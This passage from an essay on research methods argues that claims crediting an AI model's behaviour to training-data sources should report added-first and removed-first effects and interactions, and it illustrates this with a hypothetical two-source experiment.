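Decision-makers may not want a range. According to a story in a VoxEU column, an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range of likely values, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A former director of the US Congressional Budget Office also expected Congress to be highly displeased with ranges.

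The economist Manski argues that analysts should report ranges instead of feigning certainty, and that decision theory can help people use those ranges to make reasonable choices. This advice suits forecasts better than attribution. A forecaster gives a range when the data don't establish what a policy would do, but in the A and B experiment, the developer already knows what each option would do. If the rate has to be below 5%, the developer must drop both sources, even though the ranges for A and B overlap heavily.

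The objection is therefore right that ranges are a poor basis for decisions, but so is any single share. Weitze makes a similar point and recommends comparing options directly when possible. He thinks attribution is more useful for communication, for instance when nobody knows yet what decision the results will be used for.

### A short reporting standard

Medicine already has detailed rules for reporting experiments that combine treatments. An international panel of 104 people helped develop the checklist in *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials*, which modifies 16 of the 37 items in the general checklist for trials and adds one. Good practice is still uncommon. Kahan and colleagues couldn't find a trial that clearly stated whether it aimed to estimate a treatment's effect with or without the other treatment, so they adapted two published reports as examples.

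Much of their advice carries over to claims about AI models. A report that credits a cause with a behaviour should:

1. Name the contrast, including what replaced the cause when the researchers removed it.
2. Describe the reference state of the other causes.
3. Give the order of analysis and, for training, the order of events.
4. Name the scale.
5. Give the added-first and removed-first figures for each cause, and the interaction, with margins of error.
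6. Give the result for every combination tested, and list the important ones that nobody tested.
7. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and say how many.

Researchers should choose the main comparison before they see the results. Kahan and colleagues warn that letting a test for interaction decide which analysis to use can bias the results, even when the treatments don't interact.

An average over all orders can't replace the separate figures. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) notes that Shapley values, which are such averages, don't distinguish between causes that act alone, causes that overlap and causes that work only together. Two fully redundant causes get half the credit each, and so do two jointly necessary ones. The added-first and removed-first figures distinguish these two cases.

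The interaction should be reported on its own line because it can't be credited to either cause alone. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares it to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water.

If there are too many causes to test every combination, researchers can report which combinations they tested and avoid claims that depend on the others.

### The A and B experiment, reported in full

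Suppose the developer trains each of the four versions five times with different random seeds, and the rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The margin of error is then about 3 points for the effect of adding or removing a source. It is about 4 points for the interaction, which combines four averages instead of two. A report could read:

> We trained the model with and without each source, kept the rest of the training unchanged, and measured the percentage of tests in which the model showed the behaviour, averaged over five runs. The rate was 2% with neither source, 30% with A only, 26% with B only, and 34% with both. Of the 32-point increase, A contributes 28 points if it is added first (without B) and 8 if it is removed first (with B present). B contributes 24 points if it is added first (without A) and 4 if it is removed first (with A present). The interaction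 is −20 points, so 20 of the 32 points could come from either source. We mixed both sources in a single stage and did not test training on them in separate stages, other amounts of each source, or other base models.

Someone could summarise the same data as "Source A accounts for 28 of the 32 points, so it is the main cause of the behaviour." The figure is correct, but it measures A's contribution when B is absent, and a reader would probably expect removing A to solve most of the problem. A sound summary is "Either source alone produces most of the behaviour, so removing A lowers the rate only from 34% to 26%, while removing both lowers it to 2%."
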